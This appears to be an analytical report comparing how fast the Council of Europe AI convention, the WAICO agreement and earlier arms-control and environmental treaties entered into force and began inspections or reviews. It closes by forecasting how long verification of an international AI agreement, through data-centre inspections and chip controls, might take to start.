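The Paris Agreement entered into force within months, partly because it let each government choose its own target. The first two treaties devoted to AI also require little of governments, yet one of them has been slow to enter into force. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. It was still not in force 821 days later, on 5 December 2026. The second treaty, which creates the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), needs only three ratifications, and China and Russia both approved it within about four months of the signing.

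| Treaty | Date | Step | Days after opening for signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe | 17 May 2024 | Governments adopt the text | −111 |
| Council of Europe | 5 September 2024 | Convention opens; ten parties sign | 0 |
| Council of Europe | 15 May 2026 | EU ratifies | 617 |
| Council of Europe | 15 June 2026 | Albania becomes the 21st signatory | 648 |
| WAICO | 26 July 2025 | China proposes the organisation | −355 |
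| WAICO | 16 July 2026 | 29 states sign | 0 |
| WAICO | 6 November 2026 | China's legislature ratifies | 113 |
| WAICO | 18 November 2026 | Russia publishes its acceptance | 125 |

The adoption date comes from CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), and the date of China's proposal comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*.

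### Five ratifications, including three members

The convention took about five years to negotiate. According to the Council of Europe, one committee began studying in 2019 whether such a treaty was feasible, and a second took over in 2022 and negotiated the text. All 46 of the Council's members took part, along with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Japan and Israel.

Under Article 30, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period, so the total wait is between three and four months. If the last ratification needed came on 10 December 2026, for example, the three months would end on 10 March 2027 and the convention would enter into force on 1 April.

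The EU's ratification counts towards the five the convention needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately, since the EU acts for them on matters within its powers. That leaves 19 Council of Europe members that could supply the three ratifications, and 15 of them have signed. The other signatories are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. If all five ratified, the convention would have six ratifications but still would not take effect, because none would be from a Council of Europe member.

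Unlike the nuclear test ban treaty's clause, this one does not let any single state block entry into force. Ratification by any three of the 15 and one more signatory of any kind would be enough, and San Marino's would count as much as Britain's.

### Not in force in December 2026

Several accounts get the convention's status wrong. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, announced that enough states had ratified the convention, including Britain, France and Norway, for it to enter into force on 1 November 2025. But Britain and Norway had only signed it, and France had done neither. Another website's *Global Artificial Intelligence Treaty Ratification* wrongly says the convention had passed its ratification threshold by early 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean,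 wrote in August 2026 that nobody had ratified the convention, although the EU had done so three months earlier.

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatures, one ratification and no date of entry into force. Under Article 30, even if four more signatories had ratified the next day, the convention could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027, so it cannot be in force in December 2026. Its time to entry into force will therefore be at least 879 days, more than twice the 422 days implied by the false date of November 2025.

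The sources do not explain why ratification has been so slow, but the clause gives governments little reason to hurry. They have no deadline until the fifth ratification, and they lose almost nothing by waiting. Early members will shape the reporting rules, but that is a much weaker incentive than a vote at the first Paris Agreement meeting was in 2016. The EU ratified the Paris Agreement in 166 days, with that meeting only weeks away, but took 617 days to ratify the AI convention.

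The EU also had less to do than most signatories because it had already adopted its AI Act. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study of the convention's negotiation, says the EU needed to make sure that the convention and the Act did not conflict. When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply it to companies through the Act. Other signatories may first have to write new laws.

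Delay also keeps the membership small. States that did not help negotiate the convention, such as China and India, can join only after it enters into force, by invitation and with the consent of every party (Article 31). *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* concludes that the convention's value will depend on whether states outside Europe ratify it.

### Reports and national oversight, but no inspectors

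The convention requires governments to ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, they must assess risks, give people a way to complain about decisions made with AI, and make sure people are told when they are dealing with a machine. The rules apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a government can either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second.

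Oversight has three parts:

- **National bodies.** Under Article 26, each party must have at least one body that oversees compliance within its own country. The body must be independent and have the powers, expertise and money it needs.
- **Reports.** Under Article 24, each party must report on what it has done to apply the convention to public authorities and companies. The first report is due within two years of the state becoming a party, and later ones follow periodically.
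- **A conference of the parties.** Government representatives will meet to discuss how well the convention is working. They will also decide on the format of the reports, so the rules for reporting do not yet exist.

No party can inspect another, and the convention creates no international staff with a right of entry. A national body could visit a company or demand its records only if its own country's law allowed it. Foreign governments would learn the results mainly from that country's report. Unlike the Paris Agreement, the AI convention does not require sending each report to experts from other countries.

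If the last missing ratification arrived in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027. The first reports would be due by 1 April 2029, about four and a half years (1,669 days) after the convention opened for signature. States that joined later would have later deadlines. Two years from entry into force to the first reports is quick compared with the Paris Agreement, though Paris required detailed emissions figures in a common format.

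The national bodies could start work sooner, and some already exist under domestic law. But their first checks would be a poor equivalent of a first international inspection, because no other government would take part or have a right to see the findings.

### WAICO's low threshold

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and governments signed its founding agreement less than a year later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), counts 29 signatories on the first day, including Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Pakistan. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July. By 9 November the ministry referred to 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026).

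According to Magliveras, Article 15 brings the agreement into force after three ratifications. China was the first to ratify, and its legislature voted for the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement by a decree published on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China (Sputnik, 2026). Acceptance normally has the same legal effect as ratification once Russia has notified China. Russia's acceptance therefore appeared to leave the agreement one ratification short of the three it needs.

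The WAICO agreement could therefore enter into force faster than any other treaty described so far. If it takes effect as soon as a third state ratifies, a third ratification by 7 January 2027 would beat the INF Treaty's 176 days. However, WAICO's conditions are easier to meet. The INF Treaty needed the agreement of two particular governments, both of which were giving up missiles, while WAICO needs any three of its 38 founding members, none of which is giving up anything.

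Magliveras points out that with a threshold this low, WAICO could begin with three members and no way of knowing when the rest will ratify. Its governing Council needs two thirds of the members present to meet, and it tries to decide by consensus before turning to a vote, which requires two thirds of the members voting. With three members, two could hold a meeting, and Magliveras warns that a single vote could then decide a question. That could happen only if the other member abstained, since one vote out of two falls short of two thirds. His broader concern is still sound, because an organisation of three members would hardly be global.

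### What WAICO can do

According to Magliveras's article-by-article review of the agreement, WAICO is meant to spread access to AI, help poorer countries build expertise, match countries that need AI services with those that can supply them, and coordinate technical standards. It will also encourage open-source development and support discussions at the United Nations. Article 3 limits it to civilian AI.

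None of these functions involves verification. Magliveras describes no limits on AI development, no duty to declare computing facilities or models, and no right to inspect anything. One of WAICO's stated purposes is to address AI risks, but it is meant to do this through cooperation and sharing good practice. The agreement sets up only the Council and a secretariat. WAICO was still choosing its leaders when SESEC described it in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

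WAICO might gain a larger role later. Its Council can set up subsidiary bodies, and Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce binding rules without a new treaty. But a new body would not by itself have the right to enter a data centre. WAICO has no inspectors, and even the IAEA, which already had them, needed each state's consent to inspect under the NPT. WAICO can also accept money from companies with its Council's approval, which could create a conflict of interest if it were ever asked to check on them.

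Members can leave on one year's notice, twice what the INF Treaty required. The longer notice matters little, because the organisation requires so few things of its members.

### The earlier treaties at the same age

By 5 December 2026, 142 days had passed since the WAICO agreement opened for signature, and 821 days since the Council of Europe convention did.

| Treaty | After 142 days | After 821 days |
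|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Not in force; mock inspections under way | In force; inspections running for 20 months |
| CFE Treaty | Not in force; parts applied provisionally | In force; baseline inspections finished |
| START I | Not in force | Not in force; waiting for Ukraine |
| New START | Not in force; waiting for the Senate | In force; inspections running |
| NPT | Not in force | In force; no inspection agreements yet |
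| Chemical Weapons Convention | Not in force; preparatory commission at work | Not in force; preparatory commission at work |
| Nuclear test ban | Not in force; preparatory commission at work | Not in force; no monitoring stations certified |
| Paris Agreement | Not in force; United States and China have joined | In force; main reporting rules unfinished |
| Council of Europe convention | Not in force; 11 signatures, no ratifications | Not in force; one ratification recorded |
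| WAICO agreement | Two approvals reported; three needed | Not yet reached |

Five of the eight earlier treaties were in force 821 days after opening for signature. The other three all had harder conditions to meet than the Council of Europe convention. The convention looks even slower compared with the high seas agreement, which collected 60 ratifications in 730 days.

The Council of Europe convention is therefore slow for a treaty with such a low threshold. WAICO has moved faster, probably because China proposed it, hosts it and wants it to open. Its threshold is three, so only two governments besides China have to join.

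The two preparatory commissions in the table also used the wait to prepare for verification. Neither AI treaty requires verification. A long wait for the Council of Europe convention to enter into force will leave governments no better prepared to inspect AI developers, because nobody is using the time to prepare.

### Why neither treaty tests inspection

Neither treaty provides for inspections of advanced AI development, so neither can be used to estimate how long such inspections would take to begin. The treaties are evidence only of how quickly governments ratify AI agreements that require little of them, and two cases are weak evidence even for that.

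The Council of Europe convention also leaves out most of the activity that such inspections would cover. It does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very powerful model without the convention applying, as long as it did not release the model or test it in a way that affected the public.

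Membership is another obstacle to building on either treaty. The United States has signed the Council of Europe convention but not the WAICO agreement, and China has done the reverse. Of the 37 WAICO signatories that SESEC lists, only Georgia has also signed the convention.

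## What the cases share, where they differ, and what larger datasets show

The table below lists all the cases, but only the older agreements provide evidence on how soon inspections can start. The columns for the first check and full coverage show days after entry into force, and unfinished intervals run to 5 December 2026.

| Agreement | Opened for signature | Entered into force | Days between | First inspection or report review | Full coverage | Main cause of delay |
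|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 8 Dec 1987 | 1 June 1988 | 176 | 30 | 89 | Senate approval |
| CFE Treaty | 19 Nov 1990 | 9 Nov 1992 | 721 | −115 | About 0 | Soviet collapse; every party had to ratify |
| START I | 31 July 1991 | 5 Dec 1994 | 1,223 | 86 | About 206 | Ukraine's bargaining over the NPT |
| New START | 8 Apr 2010 | 5 Feb 2011 | 303 | 67 | About 365 | Senate bargaining |
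| NPT | 1 July 1968 | 5 Mar 1970 | 612 | At least 706 | 2,829 for declared material | Separate inspection agreement for each state |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 Jan 1993 | 29 Apr 1997 | 1,567 | 33 at the earliest | About 1,100 | Wait for 65 ratifications, then for American legislation |
| Nuclear test ban | 24 Sept 1996 | Not in force | 11,029 so far | No on-site inspections; sensors working | None | 44 named states must ratify |
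| Iran nuclear deal | 14 July 2015 (agreed) | 18 Oct 2015 (took effect) | 96 | 0; inspectors already there | 90 for declared enrichment sites | Period for domestic reviews |
| Paris Agreement | 22 Apr 2016 | 4 Nov 2016 | 196 | 2,747 | Incomplete | Reporting rules left for later |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 5 Sept 2024 | Not in force | 821 so far | No inspections planned | None | Few ratifications; no deadline |
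| WAICO agreement | 16 July 2026 | Not in force | 142 so far | No inspections planned | None | Opened recently |

Among the seven treaties that have both entered into force and had a first inspection, the time taken to reach one step has little relation to the time taken to reach the other. The correlation between the treaties' rankings on the two intervals is −0.14, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate, but two treaties show how far the intervals can diverge. The Chemical Weapons Convention took the longest of the seven to enter into force, and inspectors were at work within weeks. The Paris Agreement was the second fastest to enter into force and by far the slowest to reach its first review.

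### Six explanations for speed

**Number of parties.** The INF Treaty and New START, with two parties each, entered into force within a year, but so did the Paris Agreement, with dozens. START I also began with two signatories and took more than three years. Large membership did not slow inspections either. The Chemical Weapons Convention had 87 members on its first day, and its inspectors started sooner than those of START I, which had grown to five parties. Having few parties probably helps mainly because fewer governments can block the treaty.

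**Type of threshold.** A demanding threshold can keep a treaty from entering into force, as the test ban's requirement that 44 listed states ratify has done. A low threshold does not guarantee speed, since the Council of Europe's AI convention needs only five ratifications and is still not in force. The INF Treaty required both parties to ratify, which was no obstacle because both governments wanted it.

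Comparing thresholds can also mislead, because negotiators choose them to suit the problem. *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds* (Diallo 2014), a student paper, coded 74 treaties by whether they required particular states or groups to ratify. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties did. Diallo argues that negotiators set stricter conditions where a state could benefit from other countries' restraint without restraining itself. Many of those treaties would be hard to ratify whatever the threshold, so a simple comparison probably exaggerates the delay that a strict threshold causes.

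Every agreement whose inspections began within 90 days had trained inspectors before it took effect. Preparation looks necessary for a quick start, but it isn't sufficient. The IAEA already had inspectors when the NPT entered into force, but they waited nearly two years for the first safeguards agreement under it. The test ban's preparatory commission has rehearsed on-site inspections for years but has not been able to carry out a real one.

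**Oversight terms settled in the text.** Whether the main inspection rules were settled before signature is the explanation that best fits the wait for a first inspection. They were settled in five of the seven treaties that have completed both intervals, and all five had a first inspection within 86 days of entry into force. In the NPT and the Paris Agreement, essential terms were left for later, and the waits were 706 and 2,747 days. If settling the terms made no difference, the chance that these two would be the slowest of the seven is 1 in 21. That is suggestive, but weaker evidence than it sounds, because the explanation came from the same seven cases.

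Agreed inspection rules do not guarantee prompt inspections. The test ban's inspection rules cannot apply until the treaty is in force, and American commercial plants stayed closed to inspectors for three years despite the rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

**Domestic law.** That last delay came from missing legislation, and most of the wait for New START was for Senate approval. But the Senate approved the INF Treaty in 171 days under the same two-thirds rule. The EU's slow ratification of the AI convention shows that having the necessary law in place does not guarantee speed either.

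Individual legislators, rather than the rules, may cause some of the delay. In *Wait 'til next year?*, a dissertation on ratification of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea and its related treaties, Irish (2013) finds that earlier research overestimated the importance of national leaders and underestimated that of legislators and the formal requirements for ratification.

**Political will.** Almost every fast treaty had determined governments behind it, but this explanation is circular if speed is the only evidence of determination. It is better to look for separate evidence of support. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the test ban by an overwhelming majority, and it is still not in force. START I took two more years to enter into force after American and Russian legislators had both approved it. Strong support from most governments is not enough when one reluctant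 government can hold up the rest.

States can also lose enthusiasm between signing and ratifying. Elsig and Milewicz, in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, report that the number of signatories to a 1999 convention against financing terrorism rose from 42 to 131 in the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but many of the same countries were slow to ratify it. Their analysis of 52 treaties found that taking part in negotiations made states more likely to sign but did not reliably lead to ratification. Diplomats who had helped write a treaty wanted their governments to sign it, but had little influence over parliaments.

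Researchers disagree about whether governments also need to trust each other. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, argue that verified agreements require mutual trust at a time when both sides are highly vulnerable. Bennett concludes from interviews with negotiators that trust makes the process smoother but is not essential, because states sign arms control treaties out of self-interest. The INF Treaty supports Bennett's conclusion. American negotiators expected cheating at a Soviet missile plant, so the treaty's inspectors measured railcars at the plant's gates.

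### Typical waits in larger samples

Eleven hand-picked cases cannot show what is normal. Researchers have timed ratification in much larger samples, though none of the studies below measures how long inspections took to start.

Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit that works on intellectual property, compiled the dates of 50 treaties. The median time from agreement to entry into force was 3.56 years for the 29 treaties on intellectual property and 1.86 years for the 21 on other subjects, such as human rights and climate change. The medians include only 24 and 19 of these treaties, respectively, because the rest were not in force or have no interval listed.

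The compilation also dates the ban on anti-personnel mines to 2009 instead of 1999. Correcting the error lowers the median for the second group only slightly, to 1.81 years, but cuts its mean from 3.42 years to 2.89. A median is the middle value, so one extreme figure barely moves it.

The intellectual property treaties in the compilation needed a median of five ratifications and the others a median of twenty, yet the intellectual property treaties took nearly twice as long to enter into force. A 1973 agreement on classifying the pictures used in trademarks needed five ratifications and took 12 years, while the United Nations climate convention needed fifty and took less than two years. This is probably because few governments considered trademark pictures urgent. The Council of Europe convention is therefore not unusual in combining a low threshold with a long wait.

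Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, measured how long 61 environmental treaties adopted from 1972 onwards took to become binding on each of 31 European parties, counting the European Community as one. The average was 4.16 years, and the averages for individual parties ranged from 3 to about 6.5 years. Treaties on the atmosphere took 2.5 years on average, and those on river and sea pollution took 5.2. Korula expected communist governments to differ from democratic ones but found no significant difference.

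Individual treaties vary even more. *Environmental ratification moves* (2024) collected 4,467 ratification dates for 51 environmental treaties and calculated each treaty's median time from adoption to ratification. The median was 328 days for the Paris Agreement and 4,812 days, or about 13 years, for a 1997 convention on shared rivers. The Paris Agreement also entered into force 328 days after adoption, so about half its parties in the dataset had ratified by then.

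### Why unfinished treaties matter

Averages like Korula's leave out the worst delays. The study included only treaties already in force, so it excluded the Law of the Sea convention, which governments adopted in 1982 but which did not take effect until 1994. Including it would not have changed the average much, but the same rule excluded any other treaty that had stalled. Korula also cites an average of 5.8 years for 33 environmental agreements, a sample restricted in the same way.

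This is selection bias, in which the way researchers choose their cases distorts the result, sometimes by a lot. The Union of International Associations notes that by June 1968 only 138 of the 179 multilateral treaties deposited with the United Nations Secretary-General had entered into force. An average based on the 138 would leave out the other 23 per cent. The bias is worse for recent treaties, because one that opened for signature two years ago can be counted only if it entered into force in less than two years.

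Milewicz and Snidal's *Cooperation by Treaty* lists 66 multilateral treaties adopted between 1945 and 2008, of which 62 were in force when the list was compiled. Among those 62, the median difference between the year of adoption and the year of entry into force is three years. The median is still three years if the other four, including the test ban, are counted as longer waits. A mean for all 66 would require entry-into-force dates for those four, while a median is usable as long as most of the treaties have entered into force.

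Survival analysis makes fuller use of unfinished cases. Medical researchers developed much of it to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a trial. If a treaty has not entered into force after 821 days, researchers know only that its final time will exceed 821 days, and statisticians call the case right-censored.

The simplest version, the Kaplan–Meier method, starts with the share of treaties not yet in force at 100 per cent. Each time a treaty enters into force, the researcher multiplies the share by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number still waiting just before. A treaty that has not entered into force counts towards n until its last day of observation. The next table applies the method to the ten treaties above, leaving out the Iran deal because nobody had to ratify it.

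| Days after opening | Event | Number waiting just before | Share not in force afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 142 | WAICO: observation ends | 10 | 100% |
| 176 | INF Treaty enters into force | 9 | 89% |
| 196 | Paris Agreement enters into force | 8 | 78% |
| 303 | New START enters into force | 7 | 67% |
| 612 | NPT enters into force | 6 | 56% |
| 721 | CFE Treaty enters into force | 5 | 44% |
| 821 | Council of Europe convention: observation ends | 4 | 44% |
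| 1,223 | START I enters into force | 3 | 30% |
| 1,567 | Chemical Weapons Convention enters into force | 2 | 15% |
| 11,029 | Test ban: observation ends | 1 | 15% |

The share first falls below half on day 721, so the estimated median is 721 days. The median of the seven finished treaties alone is 612 days, almost four months shorter. The method assumes that an unfinished treaty has the same prospects as others that have waited equally long, which is reasonable for WAICO because it had not had much time. The ten treaties are not a random sample, so 721 days describes these cases and is not a general forecast.

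### Investment treaties and legislatures

*Delayed Ratification* (Haftel and Thompson 2011) uses survival analysis to study 2,595 bilateral investment treaties signed between 1959 and 2007. The texts were fairly uniform, so differences in wording could not explain much of the variation in how long the treaties took to enter into force. About half were in force within two years of signature, but more than a fifth were still not in force by 2007, including one that France and Chad had signed in 1960.

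In their data, more than 90 per cent of the treaties that had entered into force had done so within five years, but 60 per cent of those not in force were already at least five years old. Leaving out the second group would introduce selection bias and make long delays look rare.

The study scored each treaty by the stricter of the two countries' approval rules. Its model predicted that almost all treaties would be in force within five years if neither government needed its legislature's consent, but only about half if one country needed a majority in both houses. In practice, countries ranged from Japan, which had brought all 15 of its investment treaties into force, to Brazil, which had signed 14 in the 1990s and ratified none.

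These results strengthen the case that domestic law causes delay, because a sample this large can separate the effect of approval rules from many other influences. They also weaken the idea that having few parties makes a treaty enter into force quickly. But investment treaties attract little public attention and involve no arms inspectors, so the percentages may not apply to arms control.

### A 2 per cent chance each year

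*A Comparison of International and Domestic Sources of Global Governance Dynamics* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2010) covers 180 countries and 255 environmental treaties that opened between 1950 and 2000. In each of the first few years, a country that had not yet ratified a given treaty had about a 2 per cent chance of doing so. From about the fourth year, the chance fell to around 1 per cent.

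If 2 per cent of the states still outside a treaty joined each year, about 82 per cent would remain outside after ten years (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82). The observed rate declines after the early years, so the share would be nearer 87 per cent. The average treaty had 17 ratifications after five years.

A treaty can still enter into force quickly at these rates if its threshold is low. Suppose N states each have the same yearly chance p of ratifying. The number of ratifications should reach k after about ln(1 − k/N) / ln(1 − p) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. With 180 states and a 2 per cent chance, the formula gives these waits:

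| Requirement | Approximate wait |
|---|---|
| Any 5 states | 1.4 years |
| Any 20 states | 5.8 years |
| Any 65 states | 22 years |
| One named state | 34 years for an even chance |

The Chemical Weapons Convention collected 65 ratifications in 3.8 years, not 22. The average rate is a poor guide to prominent global treaties, partly because only 113 of the 255 treaties had no obvious regional focus, and most countries had little reason to join many of the others. Countries also influence each other's decisions, which the formula does not account for. In the study, a state was more likely to ratify once others in its region had.

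The calculation is more useful for comparing clauses than for predicting dates. The wait for a named state to ratify also depends on the state, because large states vary in how often they ratify treaties. By 2000, Germany had ratified 132 of the 255 treaties, the United States 74 and China 50.

### Whether strict oversight slows ratification

The evidence is mixed on whether governments hesitate longer over treaties that let inspectors in. Spilker and Koubi analysed 220 environmental treaties and 162 countries between 1950 and 2000. They found that states were less likely to ratify "hard" treaties, which have stronger legal commitments, and less likely to ratify any treaty if their legislature had to approve it by a supermajority.

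Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, object to treating strictness as a single quality. A treaty can have precise obligations but little monitoring, or the reverse, and each feature may affect participation differently.

Research on arms control has not found that verification makes signatories less likely to ratify a treaty. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) used a database of 128 agreements, built by the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University, to compare treaties by the share of signatories that had not ratified. That share had no statistically significant relationship with the number of verification mechanisms or with whether a treaty had two parties or more. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly fewer missing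 ratifications. The researchers suspect that domestic politics matters more, but say that the data cannot show this.

Their study came out of a two-day research event and has clear limits. It counts mechanisms without weighting them, so a routine notification counts as much as a surprise inspection. The share of missing ratifications does not measure how long the others took. Some of the figures were also out of date. The article gives 33 signatories that had not ratified the Arms Trade Treaty, then notes that United Nations records now show 25.

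*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), from the same event, measured verification more carefully. It scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, giving the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access. START I (58.69), New START (56.84), the INF Treaty (53.74) and the Iran deal (48.82) scored highest. START I was slow to take effect because of Ukraine, not its inspection rules, and the other three took effect in under a year.

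The comparison has its own selection problem. Governments usually remove inspection rules they cannot accept before anyone signs, or abandon the talks, so the treaties signed with strict inspections are those whose governments had already accepted the inspections. Strict oversight may therefore cause long delays before signature but little delay afterward.

### Treaties that never gained inspections

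Many arms control treaties avoid that difficulty by having no oversight. Wan and colleagues sorted the 128 agreements in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database, which date from 1817 to 2021, into four groups. In the most demanding group, an independent body can check what states report. In the next, states report on themselves, and in the third they can only raise concerns with each other. The fourth and largest group, with about 50 agreements (nearly 40 per cent), has no oversight.

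The article's heading refers to 40 per cent of "all regulated weapons", but the researchers counted agreements, which vary enormously in importance. The period also matters, since some of the agreements predate modern inspection by a century or more. The researchers count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. They use "independent" loosely, since one of the last two is New START, under which American and Russian teams inspected each other. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, the centre's papers introducing the database were still forthcoming, which makes the coding harder to check.

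The Biological Weapons Convention shows how long a major treaty can go without inspections. Governments adopted it in 1972 to ban the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and it entered into force in 1975. That delay of about three years is ordinary by the measure most datasets use, but the treaty has now been in force for 51 years without routine inspections or an inspectorate. Wan, Miars and colleagues scored it 18.82 out of 100, about a third of START I's score.

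Governments later negotiated a protocol to add the verification rules that the original text lacked, but major powers blocked it in 2001, according to Wan, Tefera and colleagues. Biological research is difficult to inspect because the same equipment and organisms can be used for medicine or weapons. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention faced a similar problem with commercial chemicals but still included inspection rules, so technical difficulty only partly explains why the biological treaty lacks them.

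The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023) notes that annual State Department reports have raised concerns about Russian compliance with the biological convention. That convention has no inspectorate to investigate such concerns, whereas under the chemical convention a government could request a challenge inspection.

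## What the precedents imply for an AI agreement with inspections

The two existing AI treaties, like the Biological Weapons Convention, do not provide for inspections. Estimates of how soon inspectors could check advanced AI development therefore rest on forecasts and comparisons with older treaties. In 2023 Oliver Guest of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated how long the United States and China would take to sign an agreement. A follow-up from the Bristol AI Safety Centre estimated how long oversight would then take to start working.

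### Guest's forecast of four years to signature

Guest considered an agreement to ban some training runs, the long computations in which thousands of specialised chips build an AI model from data. The ban would cover runs likely to produce a powerful system with aims its developers did not intend, and would use a run's size as one rough measure of danger. Members would accept on-site inspections and monitoring devices on chips, and might also have to keep AI chips from non-members.

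The forecast starts from a "risk awareness moment" among officials and the public, when concern about extreme risks becomes high enough to make extreme measures possible. Guest expected an agreement to be signed about four years after that moment, with a 90 per cent interval of two to eight years.

The four years apply only if both governments negotiate seriously and would eventually succeed. Guest gave that about a 40 per cent chance, even after widespread alarm and a determined campaign by advocates. The figure combines a 60 per cent chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they wanted with a 70 per cent chance that serious talks with China would follow.

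Guest began with the average negotiating times of five classes of past agreement.

| Class of agreement | Weight | Average (years) | Period measured | Contribution (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear arms control | 10% | 3.4 | Start of formal talks to signature | 0.34 |
| First agreements on major categories of nuclear weapon | 20% | 3.9 | Start of formal talks to signature | 0.78 |
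| Safeguards agreements of richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | Joining the NPT to the agreement's entry into force | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | First written proposal to signature | 0.58 |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 | First written proposal to signature | 0.96 |
| Total | 100% | | | 4.54 |

The safeguards class contributes the most to the 4.5-year average, but it measures the time to entry into force, while the other four classes measure only the time to signature. It therefore includes ratification and the years in which governments missed their deadlines. Without it, the contributions total 2.66 years and the weights total 80 per cent, so the average is 2.66 / 0.8, or about 3.3 years.

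Guest reduced the 4.5-year average to four years, mainly because frightened leaders should negotiate faster. Subtracting the same half-year from the lower average gives just under three years. That may be too short, because all the classes include only agreements that governments eventually concluded, not talks that are still under way.

The 9.4-year figure is better evidence of how long countries might take after signature if an AI agreement promised inspections but left each government to negotiate its own terms, as the NPT did.

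### From signature to working oversight

Guest gave a 70 per cent chance that, within six months of signature, the agreement would be either fully in force or "informally mostly followed". Guest expected that two more months of thought might move the figure to anywhere between 40 and 80 per cent.

A forecast of 70 per cent would be too high for entry into force alone. Of the seven treaties that have both entered into force and had a first inspection or review, only the INF Treaty took effect within six months of signature, with a week to spare. The Paris Agreement took about two weeks longer than six months. States can begin complying informally before a treaty takes effect, as the Soviet successor states did when they began eliminating weapons before START I was in force. But satellites could observe much of that work, and they may not be able to distinguish a secret training run from any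 other use of a data centre.

Guest acknowledged in the forecast that a long delay would be likely if countries did not trust each other without rigorous verification and if that verification was complex to set up. This describes the United States and China fairly well. Guest gave the possibility little weight, assuming that negotiators would work out the details during the talks, but had not studied how long verification usually takes to set up.

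The Bristol follow-up estimated that an inspection body would need about six months to carry out its first audit and that full oversight would take 6 to 12 months. If companies cooperated and preparations began early, the wait might shrink to one to three months. The paper based the six-month figure on its author's intuition, but also cited four precedents.

The best precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspections began within weeks of entry into force, though only after four years of preparation. The test ban's commission and the IAEA show that a body can exist for years before it is allowed to inspect under a treaty.

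The fourth precedent was the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. NATO members and former Warsaw Pact states signed it in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, and its consultative commission began work that year. But the treaty did not enter into force until 1 January 2002, 3,570 days (9.8 years) after signature.

The Open Skies treaty needed twenty ratifications, including those of its two depositaries and of every state that had to accept a large quota of flights. Russia and Belarus were among these required states, and they did not complete ratification until November 2001. Members flew trial missions during the wait, and flights under the treaty began in 2002. The founding of the treaty's commission, in the year of signature, was therefore a very poor guide to when oversight would start.

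The follow-up acknowledged that founding a body does not make its inspections operational. Its range of 6 to 12 months is plausible for an agreement that has already entered into force, has inspection rules in its text and has trained staff. A range of one to three months also has precedents, including the INF Treaty and New START. Neither range includes the time needed to ratify the agreement or invent equipment.

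### What AI inspectors would need

AI inspectors would first need a list of chips and data centres to check. They would need access to buildings that mostly belong to private companies, which would require many countries to pass implementing legislation. They would also need equipment that both the host and the inspecting state trust, and staff who understand how engineers build and run large AI systems.

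Some of the work of verifying an AI agreement resembles counting missiles. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count its chips, seal the racks and install cameras to make sure nothing leaves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that such inspections could start immediately if governments granted access.

Checking what the chips are doing is much harder. The same chips can train a new model or run a finished one (inference). Inspectors might have to tell the two apart without seeing a company's code, its customers' data or military secrets.

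One method is to limit the speed of connections between chips. Training a model across many chips requires them to exchange much more data than producing text from a finished model does. Inspectors could allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow connections between groups. The data centre could still run finished models for customers but could not efficiently combine its chips for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring.

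Other tools would take years to develop.

| Tool | Purpose | Estimated time to readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their locations | Gives inspectors a list to check | Under 1 year |
| Secure processor added to existing chips | Checks computations without revealing their contents | 1–3 years |
| Location tracking by signal response times | Shows roughly where a chip is | 2–4 years |
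| New chips with stronger built-in security | Resist tampering by the owner | 2–5 years |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | Allow AI use without new training | At least 2 years, plus mass production |

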